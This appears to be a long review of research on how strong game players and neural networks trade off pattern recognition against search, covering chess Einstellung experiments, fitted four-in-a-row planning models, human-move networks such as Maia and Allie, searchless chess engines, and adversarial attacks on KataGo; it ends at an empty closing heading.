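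In *Working Memory in Chess* (1996), Robbins and colleagues tested the effects of mental load on players of widely differing strength. Blocking silent speech made no difference to how well players remembered positions. Tapping keys in a pattern, which occupies visual and spatial memory, made recall worse, as did producing random letters, which takes up general attention. Saariluoma had reported a similar contrast between spatial and verbal tasks in 1992. The results were much the same when players chose moves in tactical positions, except that producing random letters impaired their choices far more than it had impaired recall.

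None of the experiments found a difference between strong and weak players in how much the second task hurt them. If masters depended mainly on recognition, it should have hurt them less than it hurt weaker players. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite Holding's 1992 review for the view that interfering with search seems to affect experts more than novices.

These results are evidence against the idea that masters hardly need to search, at least in tactical positions. The evidence would be stronger if the second tasks had interfered only with search, but the spatial and random-letter tasks also disrupted memory for a position seen briefly, and chunking theory explains that memory by recognition. The tasks may therefore have impaired strong players' recognition as well as their search, so an equal overall loss doesn't show that strong and weak players were impaired in the same way.

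### Familiar solutions that hide better ones

The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 that practice with one method can stop people from noticing a better one. He taught people a way to solve puzzles about measuring water with jugs, then gave them a puzzle that also had a shorter solution. More than 80% used the long method. When the long method didn't work on the next puzzle, 64% couldn't solve it at all, compared with 5% of people who had not practised. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set.

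Saariluoma found the same thing in chess players in 1990. When a position contained a familiar solution and a better one, his players chose the better one only 11% of the time. In matched positions without the familiar solution, they chose it 69% of the time. But most of his players were not very strong, and he told players in one experiment to find a checkmate as fast as possible, which discouraged them from looking for anything better.

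Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, tested much stronger players and gave them unlimited time to find the shortest way to win. The position contained a smothered mate, a trick that chess teachers show to all young players. White gives up the queen to lure an enemy piece onto the king's last escape square, then checkmates with a knight. This took five moves, while a less familiar checkmate took three. Players who missed the shorter mate then saw a second version of the position, with one black bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked but the shorter one still did.

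The researchers also gave the second version to weaker players who had not seen the first. They then repeated the experiment with four other tactical problems, a five-minute limit and the more natural instruction to find the best move. Experts found these problems easier than the mate problem.

| Players who found the better solution | Mate, familiar solution present | Mate, familiar solution removed | Tactical problems, familiar solution present | Tactical problems, familiar solution removed |
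|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | – | 92% (with international masters) | 100% |
| International masters | 50% | 100% | 92% (with grandmasters) | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% | 69% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Class A | – | 63% | – | 91% |
| Class B | – | 13% | – | 66% |
| Class C | – | 0% | – | 47% |

(Candidate masters are the players that other studies call experts. From candidate master upwards, only players who had missed the better solution went on to the version without the familiar one.)

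All the stronger players could find the better solution once the familiar one was gone, so they didn't lack the knowledge. To measure the effect, Bilalić and colleagues looked for weaker players who did about as well without the familiar solution as stronger players did with it. International masters with the familiar solution present matched Class A players without it, masters matched Class B players, and candidate masters matched Class C players. The two groups in each pair are about 600 Elo points apart, or three standard deviations. In an ordinary game, the weaker player would have an expected score of about 3%.

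The figure of three standard deviations is only approximate. In the mate problem, the 50% for international masters is three players out of six, and the 13% for Class B is one out of eight. Candidate masters and Class C players match only because nobody in either group succeeded, so the two groups could still differ greatly. The tactical problems are better evidence because they gave a similar result with different experts and no scores of zero.

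Choosing the familiar move also did less practical harm than one might think from the numbers. The smothered mate wins by force, so the players who chose it were still winning. In the tactical problems, the familiar move still led to a clear advantage. Strong players in these experiments chose a good move when a better one was available, so the results are not evidence that masters lose games by playing from habit.

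Twelve other experts looked at both solutions to the mate problem and guessed how many players would find the shorter one. They expected 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters to find it, but only 18% of the masters and none of the candidate masters did. Already knowing the shorter solution evidently made it look easy to find.

### Where the players looked

Everyone who tried the mate problem noticed the smothered mate first, then said they were looking for a shorter solution. Bilalić and colleagues recorded the eye movements of new groups of candidate masters to see what this search involved, and they describe the results in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*.

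One group saw the position with the smothered mate, and none of them found the shorter solution. Even while they believed they were looking for alternatives, they kept looking back at the squares involved in the smothered mate and spent little time on the squares that mattered for the shorter solution. The other group saw the version without the smothered mate, and all of them found the shorter solution. They looked about equally at relevant and irrelevant squares at first, then concentrated on the key squares shortly before announcing the answer.

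Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the first idea directs attention to information that supports it and away from information that doesn't, so the player sees more reasons to believe in the idea and doesn't notice that the search is one-sided. The effect persisted even after the smothered mate was removed from the position. Experts who had first seen the position with the smothered mate then took 78 seconds to find the short mate. Comparable experts who came to the problem fresh took 37 seconds, although they had spent less time with the position.

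Eye movements can't fully establish cause and effect here. Players may have missed the short mate because they weren't looking at the right squares, or they may have kept looking at the same squares because they were still thinking about the smothered mate. Both explanations fit the main finding that a recognised solution keeps influencing the search meant to check it.

This is a worse problem for amortized search than the quick wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, because the players did check, and their intuitive answer interfered with the checking. The tree search in expert iteration partly protects against this, because the bonus for the move the network rates highest shrinks with every visit. A network playing without search lacks this protection, and researchers have seen one favour the correct move partway through its calculation and then choose a different one.

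### How grandmasters avoided the trap

More practice made these players less set in their ways, contrary to what one might expect. The odds of finding the short mate rose by a factor of 3.67 for every 100 points of rating. In the tactical problems, the factor was 1.82.

Greater effort doesn't explain this. In the mate problem, the grandmasters found the short solution a median of 7 seconds after they started looking for it. Masters and candidate masters who never found it gave up after about 8 seconds. In the tactical problems, too, players who failed searched for about as long as players of the same class who succeeded.

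Part of the explanation is that stronger players sometimes avoided the trap altogether. In the tactical problems, grandmasters and international masters saw the best move immediately in about half the cases, masters in a quarter and candidate masters in 9%. Stronger players were also more likely to find the best move later when they did not see it at once. In three of the four problems, grandmasters and international masters did so in 11 of 12 such cases, masters in 13 of 24 and candidate masters in 11 of 32.

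Bilalić and colleagues think that the strongest players have a better-developed memory for the less familiar pattern, so it comes to mind within a few seconds of the familiar one. A policy network would improve in a similar way if further training taught it to tell apart positions it had treated as alike. But nobody measured these memories, and the grandmasters may instead have calculated better in the same few seconds. A mate in three is only five plies deep, with every move forced or nearly forced, so a grandmaster may be able to find it by search in seven seconds.

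A final experiment used long-term plans instead of tactics. Twelve specialists in a particular opening saw a position where a standard plan works, and then one where a bishop on a different square makes it a mistake. All of them solved both. In a third position the bishop was still on the bad square, but a knight had moved as well, and the plan worked again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the seven other players did. Most players mentioned the plan and dismissed it, as they had correctly done in the second position. The successful grandmasters often dismissed it at first too, but after looking at the other plans and not liking them either, they went back and examined it in more detail.

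## Computer models fitted to human moves

Researchers can also infer how players search from their moves, without trying to prevent search through time limits or second tasks. They write a program with separate parts for judging positions, looking ahead and modeling attention, then adjust each part until the program plays as much like a particular person as possible. The best-fitting settings are estimates of how that person plays. Search depth can therefore be estimated from moves, without relying on players' descriptions of their thinking as think-aloud studies do.

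The method can work because each part of the model causes different mistakes. A player who overlooks an immediate win has probably not noticed it. A player who sees every immediate threat but keeps falling into traps four plies deep is probably not looking that far ahead. A player who prefers edge squares when the centre is better has misjudged their relative value. Telling these explanations apart usually takes more than one move, but a hundred are often enough.

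### A model of four-in-a-row

Chess is hard to study with this method because nobody has a short list of the features players use to judge a position. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues used a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a board with 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 10^16 unfinished positions, so players can't memorise it.

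The model judges a position $s$ by counting five features: pieces near the centre, two adjacent pieces in a line, two pieces in a line with a gap, three in a row and four in a row. Its evaluation is

$$V(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,\big[\phi_i(s,\text{self})-\phi_i(s,\text{opponent})\big]+\text{noise}$$

where $\phi_i$ counts feature $i$ and the weight $w_i$ sets its importance. A further constant makes features count for more or less when they belong to the player whose turn it is.

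To choose a move, the model builds a tree by best-first search:

1. Go to the end of the line of play that currently looks best for both sides.
2. Add every legal move from there and evaluate the resulting positions.
3. Discard any move whose value is more than a threshold $\theta$ below the best one.
4. Carry the values back up the tree, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself.
5. Stop with probability $\gamma$, or go back to step 1.

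With $\gamma$ at 0.01, the search lasts 100 rounds on average unless it solves the position first. The model also simulates lapses of attention. Before each search it drops each feature on the board with probability $\delta$, so it may overlook a particular three-in-a-row throughout the search. It also occasionally plays a random move.

The researchers fitted the model's ten parameters by finding the values that made a player's actual moves most probable. The model contains too much randomness to calculate these probabilities with a formula, so the researchers estimated them by running the model repeatedly until it picked the player's move. The more attempts this took, the lower the estimated probability. Fitting one person took about an hour on 20 processor cores.

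Van Opheusden and colleagues measured planning depth by running each fitted model on the same 5,482 positions and averaging the length of the line it rated best. This average depends mostly on $\gamma$. They measured the quality of a player's evaluations by correlating the fitted $V$ with the result of perfect play.

### Checking the model against other behaviour

Forty people played each other with no time limit. The researchers fitted the model to four-fifths of each person's moves and used it to predict the rest. It predicted the exact square 40.8% of the time. They compared it with 22 alternatives and found that features, tree search and lapses of attention were all essential for predicting people's choices. In one position, for example, a version without search rated a losing move best, and seeing why that move loses required following a forced sequence of ten moves.

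A model could predict moves without resembling the thinking behind them, so the researchers also tested this one on behaviour that played no part in the fitting. Players took longer over moves for which the model built a larger tree, with an average correlation of 0.35. For this test, the model needed an extra rule that stops the search when searching further is unlikely to change the decision. In a separate experiment, an eye tracker recorded where ten players looked. The squares they looked at matched those the model visited in its search, with a correlation of 0.54, and the match extended to moves up to seven plies ahead. When players failed to complete or block a four-in-a-row, they had usually not looked at the crucial square, which supports the idea that players miss features.

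Both correlations are moderate, and the eye movements have a second possible explanation. A player might look at a square because it is promising, without imagining the moves that lead there.

### What changed with practice

Thirty people then played computer opponents in five sessions, for about three and a half hours in all. They gained 90 ± 26 Elo points between the first session and the last, enough to score about 63% against their earlier selves. The fitted parameters divide most of this gain into three parts:

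| Change between sessions 1 and 5 | Effect on Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Deeper planning | +36 ± 11 |
| Fewer lapses of attention | +46 ± 12 |
| Quality of evaluation | −6.6 ± 3.5 |

The parts add up to about 75 points, so the model doesn't explain all of the improvement. Inferred depth rose by about one ply, although players moved slightly faster in later sessions.

Search depth rose with practice, but evaluation quality did not. If practice had mainly turned search into better judgement, evaluation quality should have risen, even if depth had not. But the participants practised for only three and a half hours, a tiny fraction of a chess master's practice, and they already had a fairly accurate idea of which features mattered.

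People who started with worse judgement did improve it. Van Opheusden and colleagues also analysed 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games. Over 100 games, these users' evaluation quality rose from 0.48 to almost 0.53, the starting level in the laboratory. Their planning became deeper and their lapses rarer, as in the laboratory. Players may have little more to learn about evaluation when it depends on five simple features. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, calls the game "relatively simple", and van Opheusden and colleagues expect knowledge of less obvious features to matter more in chess and Go.

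In one experiment, players' inferred planning depth was about 0.6 plies greater with a 20-second limit than with a 5-second limit, but they did not play better. The fitted models suggest that players with more time also overlooked more features, which cancelled the benefit of planning deeper. Alternatively, the fitting procedure may have raised the parameters for depth and overlooked features together to account for much the same moves. The usual test is to simulate players of known depth and check that fitting recovers it, but this would have taken too much computation, so the researchers showed instead that repeated fits gave similar values.

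### Recognition that looks like search

Van Opheusden and colleagues argue that better pattern recognition makes the deeper search possible. They asked 19 people who had completed the five sessions and 19 who had never played to rebuild positions they had seen for 10 seconds. In one position, 84% of the experienced players correctly rebuilt a three-in-a-row, compared with 42% of the others. If practice helps players pick out important features quickly, they can evaluate more positions per second and search deeper in the same time. This would be like speeding up the evaluation function inside a tree search, whereas a policy network used alone replaces the search. The explanation is plausible, but the memory test did not measure how fast anyone evaluated positions.

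A more basic problem is that a player's recognition can appear as search in a fitted model. Suppose a player has learned to recognise an arrangement of pieces that will soon allow two threats at once. A beginner might need to look several plies ahead to discover its value, but the experienced player sees it immediately. Amortized search would produce this kind of knowledge. If the model has no feature for the arrangement, it can reproduce the experienced player's moves only by searching deeper, so its estimate of the player's planning depth will be too high.

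Van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out extra features. One of their alternative models included additional three-piece patterns, and stronger players were still estimated to plan more deeply. The link between depth and strength held in every alternative model where they could test it. This makes it less likely that extra features explain the whole result, but it covers only the features they thought to include. If a recognition process and a search process produced identical probabilities for every move, researchers couldn't distinguish them from recorded moves, however many they had.

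The absolute planning depth is less certain than the increase. The model's best fits had depths of 4 to 6 plies, more than players said they looked ahead. One reason is that noise accumulates along each line, so the model plans later moves only loosely. Another is that its random stopping rule often continues the search after the decision has stopped changing. Estimated depth was lower with the more sensible stopping rule. Exactly when players stop searching can't be determined from their moves, but estimated depth was greater for practised players under a range of assumptions.

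### People playing a game for the first time

In expert iteration, the search is useful from the first round, when the network is still untrained. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, suggest that people start very differently. They created 121 board games by varying the size of the board, the number of pieces in a row needed to win and other rules, such as whether completing a row wins or loses.

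For their main test of move choice, 302 people played each other at tic-tac-toe and a selection of 40 new games. Nobody played the same game twice. The researchers compared the 9,892 moves with three models:

- The Intuitive Gamer looks one move ahead. It scores each move by how much it advances the player's own row and obstructs the opponent's, then chooses at random, with better moves more likely.
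- The Expert Gamer, adapted from the four-in-a-row model, searches about five plies deep and has a more sophisticated evaluation.
- The Random Gamer chooses any legal move with equal probability.

The Intuitive Gamer predicted people's moves best. On average, it assigned the moves they played about 1.7 times as much probability as the Expert Gamer did, and about twice as much as random choice. When the researchers fitted a mixture of the three models to each game, the Intuitive Gamer had the largest weight in 37 of the 41 games. It did worse in tic-tac-toe, which the players already knew, and in some games where completing a row loses. Models that search deeper did about as well late in a game, when there are fewer moves to consider.

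The shallow model also predicted how people judged games they had not yet played. Another 238 people read the rules and estimated who would win. A model that simulated about six quick games between shallow players explained 81% of the variation in the average estimates, compared with 65% when the simulated players were Expert Gamers. The most any model could have explained was about 82%.

First-time players therefore seem to begin with very little search and with general-purpose judgement that they can work out from the rules. It is hard to say how quickly they move beyond this. The four-in-a-row model gave participants an estimated search depth of about five plies in their first session, and half an hour of play is unlikely to add four plies. Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the models, since the Expert Gamer and the Intuitive Gamer differ in evaluation as well as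 depth. Collins and colleagues note that all their games belong to a familiar family, and leave open whether people approach a game like chess the same way.

Together, the two studies suggest that search depth rises early in learning. They don't test Gobet's prediction that it eventually falls, because nobody in either study had anything like a master's experience.

### Networks trained on human chess games

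Chess researchers have mostly stopped using models with separate parts. Instead, they train a policy network on millions of human moves. The network predicts human moves much better than older programs did, but it has no parameter for search depth. To test whether search matters, researchers add it to the network and see whether the predictions improve.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) introduced Maia, the first well-known network of this kind, in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million Lichess games by players in one rating band between 1100 and 1900. Each version was most accurate at predicting the moves of players rated near its own band, with peak accuracies of 51% to 53%. Leela Chess Zero reached at most 46%, and Stockfish 41%.

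Reducing Stockfish's search depth did not make it play like a weaker person. Every version tested, from depth 1 to depth 15, matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak players, and the deepest version was the best predictor of even fairly weak players' moves. Weak and strong players therefore differ in more than search depth. Weak players' errors have their own pattern, which Maia learned from examples.

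Adding a short tree search to Maia lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, probably because the search led it to moves that the people it learned from would have missed. Maia is itself a kind of amortized search, since it was trained on moves that people played after thinking, and those moves already reflected whatever they had found by calculation. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that ordinary players choose without searching.

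An accuracy of about 50% is also better than it sounds. *Maia-2* (2024), which describes a later version, points out that even the same player won't always choose the same move in the same position. The highest possible accuracy is therefore well below 100%, though nobody knows exactly what it is.

### Where a human policy falls short

A network can do well at matching human moves but fail to match human players' strength. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a network called Allie on 91 million blitz games. Allie takes the players' ratings as an input and predicts the next move, the result and how long a person would think. The predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones.

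They then had four versions of Allie, along with Maia, play a total of 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. One version used its policy alone and drew moves at random according to their probabilities. A "greedy" version always played the most probable move for a 2500-rated player. The other two added Monte Carlo tree search. One ran 50 simulations for every move, while the adaptive version averaged 50 but ran more where it predicted that a person would think longer.

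| Version of Allie | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 1134 | 2136 |
| Greedy policy | 1799 | 2260 |
| Fixed search | 1180 | 2318 |
| Adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, the policy was about as strong as the weak opponents but roughly 360 points weaker than the strongest. Always choosing the most probable move closed only a third of this gap. Adaptive search closed the whole gap, while fixed search with the same average amount of search remained about 180 points short. This fits the finding by Russek and colleagues that people think longer where thinking is more valuable.

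Yet search raised Allie's overall accuracy at predicting human moves only from 55.7% to 55.9%, and the improvement came from predictions for players rated 2300 and above. A policy can choose the same move as strong players most of the time and still lose to them through occasional blunders.

The largest network trained by Ruoss and colleagues was rated far above 2136 on Lichess without a tree search, but it had learned from Stockfish's evaluations. Allie's shortfall therefore reflects what it could learn from human moves. It is little evidence of how much knowledge a network or a person can use without searching, so it does not show that a strong player's intuition alone would earn a rating of 2136.

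Using a better network can also improve accuracy more than adding search to Allie did. Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues trained without search, predicted 57.1% of moves on Allie's test positions, and its advantage grew with the players' ratings. It has less than a quarter as many parameters as Allie. Giving it the previous seven positions as well as the current one improved its predictions substantially. Earlier positions almost never affect which move is best, but they can reveal a player's plan.

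### Adding search for the strongest players

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tested whether search could still improve Maia-3's predictions for very strong players. Matilda uses Stockfish to score the 16 moves Maia-3 rates most likely, and trains a small network to adjust their probabilities, leaving Maia-3 itself unchanged. These 16 moves include the one played 99.7% of the time, even for players rated above 3000, so Matilda almost never needs a move outside them.

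To isolate the effect of search, Carlson trained two smaller versions on the same data, one with Stockfish's scores and one without. The table gives the percentage by which each change reduced prediction error. This error is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the move played.

| Player's Lichess rating | Adding Stockfish's scores (smaller versions) | Full Matilda compared with Maia-3 (blitz only) |
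|---|---|---|
| 2700–2800 | – | 0.4% |
| 2800–2900 | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| 2900–3000 | 5.1% | 11.6% |
| Above 3000 | 9.6% | 18.5% |

The version without Stockfish's scores improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%. For players rated above 3000, the full system raised accuracy in blitz from 60.1% to 66.1%. Carlson interprets this as a division between recognition, which proposes moves, and calculation, which checks them.

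The sharp rise at 2800 partly results from the study's design. Below that rating, only the slower rapid games had Stockfish scores, so the tiny gain for blitz players at 2700–2800 can't show that they calculate less. The rise from 2.3% to 9.6% is better evidence, because every position above 2800 had scores. But only 105 players in the test were rated above 3000, and Maia-3 is less reliable at such ratings. Stockfish's scores may therefore improve predictions by identifying good moves that elite players recognise at sight but Maia-3 never learned to expect. The scores help predict a strong player's move whether the player calculated it or recognised it.

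A version for Go partly addresses this objection because its network for predicting human moves was trained on professional as well as amateur play. Adding search scores made almost no difference to predictions of strong amateurs' moves but improved predictions of professionals' moves by about 2%. The gain was similar for games from 2014–15 and from 2025, so professionals were not simply repeating moves they had learned from modern programs.

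### Search trees in written reasoning

Language models that write out their reasoning are a rare case in which researchers can read the search directly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had 27 models play four-in-a-row and extracted search trees from the 14 whose full reasoning they could see. The deepest line in a tree averaged 1.78 plies. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but depth made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for this breadth.

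They then fitted versions of the four-in-a-row model to these trees. For every language model they fitted, a version that evaluated only the position after the first move predicted choices better than one that used the whole tree. The text contained deeper lines, but they seemed to have little influence on the decision. The comparison with people is indirect, because the human trees come from a fitted model and the language models' trees came from text.

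Chen and colleagues also tested this by editing the models' reasoning, which is impossible with a human player's thoughts. In three models, they deleted the passages about the chosen move along with the final decision, then had the models choose again. The models changed their move in 32% to 60% of cases. Restoring only the passages about the move and its immediate consequences reduced the rate to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis as well lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

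## How well policy networks play with search switched off

Researchers measure the amortization gap in playing strength by comparing a network's rating when it chooses each move from a single pass with its rating when it uses tree search.

In Go, search added well over a thousand Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepMind rated the network without search at 3,055, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version of AlphaGo that beat the professional player Fan Hui. With search, AlphaGo Zero had already reached about 4,500 after three days of training. A player rated 1,400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in 3,000.

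Wang and colleagues also estimated how the gap grows with search length, using one network from KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Without search, the network played like a weak professional. Eight simulations per move added about 325 Elo points, and 512 simulations added about 1,762, which put it more than 600 points above the best human player. Part of this estimate is extrapolated from games between programs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

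### One pass, or one pass per move

A program can also play without a tree search by using its value network. It tries each legal move, runs the network on the resulting position and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. This one-ply search needs one network pass per legal move, usually 20 to 30 in total, while a policy network needs only one. Researchers often call both kinds of player "searchless".

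Ruoss and colleagues entered AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero in one tournament in three forms each:

| Elo rating | One policy pass | Every legal move scored by the value network | Tree search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

AlphaZero gains 693 rating points when it goes from one policy pass to 400 simulations, and Leela gains 566. The value player, which looks one ply ahead, closes 31% of this gap for AlphaZero and 22% for Leela, so counting it as searchless understates the gap. The gap to a full-strength program is larger still, since AlphaZero took only about 5 milliseconds to examine 400 positions in its match with Stockfish.

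Ruoss and colleagues' own networks are a borderline case of play without search. Each network takes a position and one candidate move, and predicts the chance of winning that Stockfish would give. The program runs the network once for every legal move and plays the one with the best score. Comparing every move this way resembles search, but the network never receives the position after the move.

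The largest of these networks finished the tournament 412 Elo points behind Stockfish, the program it was trained to imitate. Because Stockfish is a different program, this gap doesn't show how much search would improve the network. Doubling the network from 136 to 270 million parameters added only 40 points, and Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether larger networks would catch up.

The network also had a little help from search in its Lichess games. Its training data scored every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, so it did not learn to prefer quick mates and sometimes switched between winning plans. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, Stockfish checked them and chose one.

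Ruoss and colleagues call their network's Lichess rating against people grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster", pointing out that online ratings are well above ratings from face-to-face play and that nobody has tested such a network at classical time limits.

Some programs in this research still use a shallow search. Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation*, trained a network to place positions with similar winning chances close together. Their program considers only the three most promising moves at each step. Its rating rose from 2,115 with a two-ply search to 2,593 with six plies. These ratings come from games against weakened versions of Stockfish, so they aren't comparable with the other ratings, but the rise shows how much even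 a very narrow search can improve play.

### Chessformer

The strongest published single-pass player in 2026 uses Chessformer, the network design by Monroe and colleagues. Chessformer handles the 64 squares as separate inputs and adjusts how strongly they influence each other to suit the position. For example, it can link squares a rook's move apart early in the game and squares a king's move apart in the endgame. Monroe and colleagues trained a version with 191 million parameters on Leela's search results and compared it with older networks:

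| Player | Elo rating | Puzzles solved | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, one policy pass | 2,374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Chessformer, every legal move scored | 2,466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| Largest network from Ruoss and colleagues, every legal move scored | 2,299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Older Leela network, one policy pass | 2,096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
| Older Leela network, every legal move scored | 2,168 | 92.5% | 249 |

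With a single pass, Chessformer was 75 rating points stronger than the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues and used less than a fiftieth of the computation. Scoring every legal move added another 92 points but took about 20 times as much computation as a single pass.

Chessformer's results show that a better network matters less once search is switched on. Chessformer led the older Leela network by 278 points when both played from one policy pass, but by only 105 to 112 points when both guided a tree search. Search apparently makes up for some of a network's weaknesses. Draws probably also explain part of the change, since about half the games with search were drawn, which keeps ratings close together. Monroe and colleagues tested Chessformer with full search only in separate matches, so these figures don't give its amortization gap.

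### Positions the teacher never reached

Leela's networks learn from games in which a search chose the moves. A network playing alone makes mistakes that the search would have avoided, and these lead to positions that rarely or never occur in the training games. Its choices are less reliable there, so one mistake makes the next more likely. Statisticians call this mismatch between training inputs and later inputs covariate shift. Expert iteration in Hex reduced the problem by letting the apprentice, the network being trained, generate the training positions.

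Miłosz and colleagues showed how much the choice of training positions matters. They took a released Leela network of the Chessformer design and trained it further on the solutions to chess puzzles, excluding the test puzzles. Its accuracy on the test puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo points. Unlike puzzles, most positions in a game contain no winning move, so the network had probably become worse at ordinary positions.

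Their main experiment went the other way and trained the network on positions from its own games, played without search. After a move $a$ leads from position $s$ to position $s'$, the move's advantage is

$$A(s,a) = \big(1 - v(s')\big) - v(s)$$

where $v$ is the value network's estimate of the score for the player to move, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. If a player's expected score is 0.5 before the move and the opponent's is 0.4 after it, the advantage is 0.1, and training makes the move more likely.

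This kind of training tends to narrow a network's play too far. It can reinforce only the moves the network tries, so the network plays a favourite move more and more often until the alternatives disappear. Programmers usually prevent this with an entropy bonus, which rewards the network for spreading probability over all legal moves. But most legal moves are bad, so much of that exploration is wasted.

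Miłosz and colleagues instead penalised the network for abandoning moves that the original network had considered promising. They call this prior-directed exploration, because the original network's probabilities, the "prior", direct which moves stay in play. The penalty is

$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original network, $\pi_\theta$ the one in training, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Suppose the original network gives two moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If training cuts the second to 0.01, the divergence is 1.2. If training cuts it to 0.0001, the divergence is 3.0, and it keeps growing without limit as the probability approaches zero. With the two networks swapped in the formula, the divergence could never exceed 0.51, so dropping the move would cost little.

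### Short mates and long ones

To see what the training had done, Miłosz and colleagues used positions with a forced checkmate. They calculated the probability that a network would play the entire winning line if it drew each move at random according to its own probabilities:

| Forced mate in | Original network | Plain self-play | Self-play anchored to the original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 0.915 | 0.993 | 0.954 |
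| 2 moves | 0.819 | 0.896 | 0.894 |
| 3 moves | 0.615 | 0.492 | 0.712 |
| 4 moves | 0.344 | 0.107 | 0.411 |
| 5 moves | 0.161 | 0.011 | 0.169 |

Plain self-play made the network better at short mates but worse at long ones. For mates in five, the probability fell to about a fifteenth of its original value. With the anchored network, the probability stayed above its original value at every mate length.

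Despite the damage, the networks solved more mates in four after self-play when they always played their most probable move. The share solved rose from 77.2% to 79.2% with plain self-play, and to 81.4% with anchored self-play. The averages in the table are geometric means, which drop sharply when a network gives almost no probability to some of the solutions. After plain self-play, the network put nearly all its probability on one move in most positions, whether or not that move was right. From the start of the game, a single sequence of four plies had 99.9% of its probability, while the original network spread 95% of its probability over about 22,000 sequences. Such a network can still play well without search, but it would probably guide a search poorly, because the search relies on it to suggest alternatives.

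The gains in playing strength were small. The anchored network in the table gained 12 ± 8 Elo points, and the one from plain self-play gained 10 ± 8. The best anchored version gained 17, but the researchers picked it from many they tried, so its true gain is probably smaller. A version with the swapped penalty gained 16 but lost more of the longest mates. For comparison, 400 simulations added 566 points to an earlier Leela network's strength. Either covariate shift accounts for little of the amortization gap, or 2,000 training steps were too few to correct it.

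The training mostly corrected near misses. In 71% of the puzzle positions where the original network chose wrongly, the right move was its second choice, and anchored self-play corrected 29% of these. It corrected none of the 390 positions where the original network gave the right move a probability below 5%. A tree search can sometimes find such a move by following it far enough to show that it wins.

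### Blind spots in Go

An opponent can also steer a program into unfamiliar positions. Wang and colleagues trained networks to beat one fixed version of KataGo, using a search that predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network. The resulting adversaries lose to amateurs but beat KataGo.

One adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo was using, the adversary was ahead on points at that moment. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against the network alone, but a very short search of eight simulations per move cut that to 15%.

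Another adversary exploited a weakness that search did less to fix. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,000 games against the network alone, 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, and 72% of 50 games against it with 10 million simulations per move, which take more than an hour even on high-end home computers. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program.

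Search helps less here because it uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search won't detect the danger until it looks far enough ahead to find the capture.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each one. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, which starts a small share of self-play games from positions with rings. The researchers also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, and replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in which distant parts of the board can influence each other directly. Even with 65,536 simulations per move, every defended program remained vulnerable:

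| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Ring positions added to self-play | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | 78% |

Training against a known attack defended well against that attack, but Tseng and colleagues kept finding variants that won. Most were still based on rings, and people find the variants about equally easy to defend against. More search stopped some of them. One adversary won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round defence when the program used 512 simulations, but only 4% when the program used 4,096.

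The transformer's losses show that convolutional layers are not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes. Such positions must be rare in ordinary games, because professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness.

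### What playing strength leaves open

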